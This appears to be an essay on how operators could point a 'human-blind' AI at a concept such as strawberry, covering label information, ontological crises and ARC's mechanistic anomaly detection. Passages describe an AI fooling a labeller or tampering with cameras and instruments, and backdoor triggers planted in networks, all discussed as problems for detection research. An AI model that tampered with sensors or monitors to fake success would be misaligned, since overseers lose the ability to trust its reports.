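If we ignore fakes, a few examples can narrow the candidates considerably. Singling out one of *N* equally likely candidates takes log₂ *N* bits, or about 20 bits for a million candidates. Twenty yes-or-no answers are therefore enough if each one eliminates half of the remaining candidates.

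Labels on random objects are much less informative. Suppose each of the million candidates applies to one object in a thousand, independently of the others. Most labels will be "no", and the average label provides only about 0.011 bits, so reaching 20 bits would take about 1,750 of them. But each "yes" eliminates all but about a thousandth of the remaining wrong candidates, so one strawberry leaves about 1,000 of them, two leave about one, and three will probably leave none.

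Children's learning seems to work in a similar way. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) describe learning a word as eliminating hypotheses about its meaning. Learners never consider some hypotheses because they lack the concepts involved. One example is the grue-like hypothesis that "dog" means dogs first seen before next Monday and cats first seen later. Northwestern University's *Infants can use a few labeled examples* reports that after seeing a few labelled objects, infants refine the category using unlabelled ones.

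Real candidates are not independent. Every strawberry is a fruit, so strawberries alone can never strictly rule out "fruit". One raspberry labelled "no" rules it out, along with any other variable that responds to both strawberries and raspberries. Without a raspberry, the learner can still notice that seeing only strawberries would be an unlikely coincidence if the category were "fruit". If fruits in general are 50 times as common as strawberries, three fruits chosen at random would all be strawberries only once in 125,000 times. In *Word learning as Bayesian inference*, Tenenbaum and Xu use this kind of reasoning to explain how people generalise from so few examples. It works only if the learner assumes that a teacher picked the examples from the category the teacher had in mind.

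When the candidates form a continuum, no finite number of bits is enough to pick one out exactly. For example, further crosses between strawberries and marsh cinquefoil could produce plants with almost any share of cinquefoil ancestry, and the edge of "strawberry" could lie at any of those shares. Labels for ten well-chosen plants would narrow the edge to a range of about a tenth of a percentage point, and each further label would halve that range without reducing it to zero. With randomly chosen plants, halving the range requires doubling the number of examples. Locating 50 such edges to one part in a thousand each takes about 500 bits.

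If Wentworth is right that natural abstractions form a discrete set, the operators mostly have to choose between separate candidates. They can also avoid the problem of a continuum by never asking for a borderline case, because an AI can copy a typical strawberry without an exact boundary for the category.

More examples do not help in the same way with fakes. One bit is enough to choose between "strawberry" and "whatever makes the labeller press the button". But as long as the labeller makes no mistakes, both theories predict every label correctly, so the labels never provide that bit. When she makes a mistake, her label is evidence for the second theory.

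### What the labels reveal about people

Labels could also leak some information about people into a model meant to have none. Twenty yes-or-no labels carry at most 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. That is far too little to convey a theory of human psychology, but the model could infer from the labels that something outside it is sorting objects.

A large set of careless labels can reveal more about the labeller than a small set of careful ones. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong. A learner that minimizes the length of its description of the labels needs about 808 bits to list the mistakes. Any theory of the labeller that explains them in fewer bits, such as that she gets tired in the afternoon, would shorten the description. Twenty correct labels contain no mistakes for such a theory to explain. For a human-blind model, a few careful labels are therefore better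 than many careless ones, even if the large set would produce a more accurate classifier.

The choice of objects can reveal more than the labels do, because choosing 20 objects from 1,000 can convey up to 138 bits. Operators could choose at random, which would reveal nothing about what they find confusing, but then most of the labels would be uninformative.

Growers also leave traces in real strawberries, but a plastic one reveals much more about people, since it implies that somebody wanted a thing that looks like fruit but has no sugar or cells. Its paint probably matches a strawberry's colour only for human eyes, which have three kinds of colour receptor. A model with a spectrometer could compare the real and plastic strawberries and learn some of the differences that the intended viewer cannot see.

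Decoys that grow without human help would be better. The mock strawberry, a related plant with yellow flowers, has red fruit dotted with seeds that is easy to mistake for a strawberry. Raspberries and strawberry leaves rule out other candidate categories. The operators may not need a plastic decoy, because every real strawberry they show has cells and DNA.

### When the ontology changes

An AI's goal can also stop making sense when its model of the world changes. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal is no longer defined. He calls this an ontological crisis. Defining the goal by what the agent senses could avoid this, because its senses stay the same. De Blanc rejects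 this solution because the operators care about the world, not the signal, which the agent might manipulate.

His alternative is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and use the old values. If φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that the new state *s* corresponds to the old state *t*, then

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) U_old(*t*),

where U is the value of a state and the sum is over the old states. To find φ, he also looks for a translation in the other direction, and adjusts both until each model can stand in for the other. If you translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, you should get nearly the same answer as by predicting directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensations.

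De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then corrected to five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the corresponding end, and the new second and fourth squares with the old second and third. It split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right end. If the goal had been to stand on the old third square, the same translation would have given full value to the new fourth square and about half to the middle one, which is a less obvious reading of the original goal.

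De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and the same senses and actions, and it takes too much computation for large ones. The later translation theorem by Wentworth and Lorell does not solve the problem, because it assumes that both models make the same predictions, and an ontological crisis often starts when their predictions differ. For example, an agent that walks right from the left end expects to reach the other end after three steps in the old corridor and four in the new one.

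Another possibility is to lock the AI's ontology so that it cannot change. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* mentions restricting an AI to fundamental physics as another way to keep it largely blind to people. But the essay warns that locking might limit what an AI can learn, since new beliefs sometimes need new concepts. An AI locked into fundamental physics might also never form the category of strawberry its operators want to point at.

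### Gliders as the cause of a correlation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to the Arc Institute that trained Evo 2) has proposed a way to point a model at a category without labels. In its example, scientists observe the Game of Life through two sensors, A and B, which lie on a diagonal 25 squares apart. Each sensor reports whether its square is on, which happens 0.1% of the time. If the sensors were independent, A would be on and then B 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time. The scientists observe this a hundred times as often. They suspect that some object is travelling from A to B, but they don't know what a glider looks like.

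A model is trained to reproduce the sensor readings. Suppose it fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the squares on, runs the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs the resulting sensor readings. Gliders occur in this calculation, though nothing labels them.

The scientists then try to explain why the model produces the pattern so often. They start with a crude estimate that treats every square as independent, which predicts no connection between the sensors. They improve it by adding a sequence of events in which the five squares of a glider come on by chance, nothing blocks the glider's path, and it passes A and then B. The improved estimate predicts that the pattern should occur about 0.004% of the time, within a factor of three of the true rate. They can now use the explanation as a detector by checking, for any new case of the pattern, whether a glider appeared and had a clear path.

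Things other than gliders can produce the same sensor readings. Two unrelated events might set off both sensors, but such coincidences don't contribute to the correlation, so the scientists can exclude them by explaining the correlation rather than the pattern itself. An acorn, a small arrangement that grows into a large, spreading mess, might also set off both sensors. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for the rest, and the scientists require an explanation to account for at least 99.9%. For each new case, they search for an explanation that meets this standard on the old data but does not cover the new case. If an acorn caused the new case, an explanation that leaves out acorns qualifies, so they flag the case as possibly not a glider. The same procedure should catch a machine built to fool the sensors.

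In strawberries, shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour are correlated, and the strawberry is whatever normally makes them occur together. This definition suits a human-blind model well because the operators can supply measurements and a threshold without labelling anything. Their choice of measurements still reveals a little about them.

The method rejects an imitation strawberry, as one would hope, but surprisingly it also rejects a perfect atomic replica and a berry grown from a synthetic copy of a strawberry's genome, because in both the usual properties occur together for an unusual reason. ARC at first considered rejecting the replica a bug, then decided it was correct. By analogy, an AI asked to move a person across a room should not kill them and build a copy on the other side.

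That analogy is less convincing for fruit, because few people care about a strawberry's history the way they care about a person's survival. It also creates a problem for the strawberry task, since the AI's copy would not count as a strawberry. The operators could avoid this by using the method to check the original and then judging the copy by how well its cells match. ARC thinks its approach could also define "identical down to the cellular level", but considers this more complicated and less interesting than getting one real strawberry onto a plate.

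### What remains unsolved

The glider detector is likely to raise false alarms when gliders come from a glider gun, an arrangement that keeps producing them. These are ordinary gliders, but the scientists' explanation doesn't cover them because it includes how gliders form by chance at the start. ARC wanted to point to the latest common cause of the two sensors' firing, which is the glider as it passes A, however it formed, but was not sure this would work.

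A more general problem is that scientists searching for explanations that leave a case out could flag any new case they liked. Every new case has some feature that was rare in the old data, such as a particular combination of distant squares. The scientists could always explain the old data using only cases without that feature. ARC hopes to exclude explanations that depend on irrelevant features, but has only sketched how.

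ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the same approach with a diamond in a vault, where the aim is to tell whether the diamond is safe or someone has tampered with the cameras. One later idea was that half-finished tampering leaves the cameras disagreeing, while half-finished protection only leaves the diamond at risk. A former ARC researcher pointed out that if a thief is tampering with the cameras and the AI is defending them, removing half of the AI's actions also makes the cameras disagree, so an honest AI would appear to be tampering.

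In 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that ARC had mostly set it aside for the time being. Paul Christiano, who returned that year to run ARC, still expects explanations to help define goals in terms of what causes regularities. But he says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has done little on this recently, because finding explanations at all is probably harder. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

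*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) makes progress on a narrower problem. It uses networks with backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. Such a network might classify a picture as an airplane because of the airplane or because of the trigger, and the method tries to tell which by tracing the output to trusted data. It doesn't rely on the network's internal activity, because attackers can make that look normal. The test is useful, but the researchers know what the trigger is, while the operators of a strawberry-making AI would not know what kind of fake to expect.

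*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) exactly defines two kinds of anomaly. In a measurement anomaly, only the reading changes, so everything that depends on the true quantity stays the same. In a mechanistic anomaly, the quantity itself changes, and its effects may change too. A webcam image doctored to show a strawberry on an empty plate is a measurement anomaly, so a scent detector beside the plate would still register nothing. A plastic strawberry is a mechanistic anomaly because the object itself has changed, and it would not rot over the following week. Extra instruments therefore help, unless the AI can doctor all of them.

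### A specimen or a definition

Labelled samples can convey a kind. If the task is to copy one berry, the operators could put it in front of the model and mark its location with a box. The box takes six numbers, or 60 bits if each is accurate to one part in a thousand, and reveals almost nothing about people.

The model then has to keep track of what is in the box. Wentworth's essay *Pointing to a Flower* considers this problem in a simulated garden, where a user draws a boundary around one flower at the start and a program has to follow that flower. The program can't identify it by its molecules, because most of them are replaced over time, or by its appearance, because it may wilt and other flowers may look like it.

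Wentworth proposes judging an object's boundary by how much detail about the object is needed to predict things far away. If a flower moves and its boundary stays behind, predicting the arrangement of cells outside the boundary requires the full starting arrangement of the flower's cells. If the boundary moves with the flower, most of that detail can be left out. The right boundary is therefore one where any small change would increase the detail needed. He suggested testing this on a wave, which also moves and changes its material, but gave no results.

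A program can't tell from a specimen alone how much the operators mean to include. A petal also has a good boundary, so the program needs the user's outline to tell that the target is the whole flower. It also can't tell from one strawberry whether they mean that variety, all garden strawberries or fruit in general, though an AI that only copies the berry doesn't need to know.

Written definitions can be more specific, if the model can read them. Wentworth considered defining a flower as the contents of membranes that contain its DNA, plus anything within a few micrometres. He rejected this because the laboratory technique of expansion microscopy can swell a flower until its cells burst, and people would still call it the same flower. The definition also fails to separate clones, which is a problem for identifying one plant but helps in identifying a variety of strawberry.

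A human-blind model that reads DNA could accept a definition written as a DNA sequence. In principle, ten letters, or 20 bits, are enough to label each of the world's roughly 400,000 plant species uniquely. But a random ten-letter string would occur by chance several hundred times in the 800 million base pairs of a strawberry pollen grain, while a 25-letter string would occur in only about one such genome in a million. The operators would still have to find a string that all garden strawberries have and their relatives lack. The plant's leaves and roots contain that string too, so a definition of the fruit would also have to mention sugary tissue with achenes on the surface.

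The specimen is the best choice for the strawberry task. It is also the most robust to an ontological crisis, because the berry is still on the plate after the model changes, and the operators can mark it again. A definition in terms of DNA still works only if the new model can identify DNA.

The operators also have to convey "cell", which they could do by outlining a few cells in the specimen. Outlining only flesh cells would not distinguish cells from Sachs's energids, because each flesh cell has one nucleus. Outlining a young endosperm with many nuclei as a single cell would distinguish the two.
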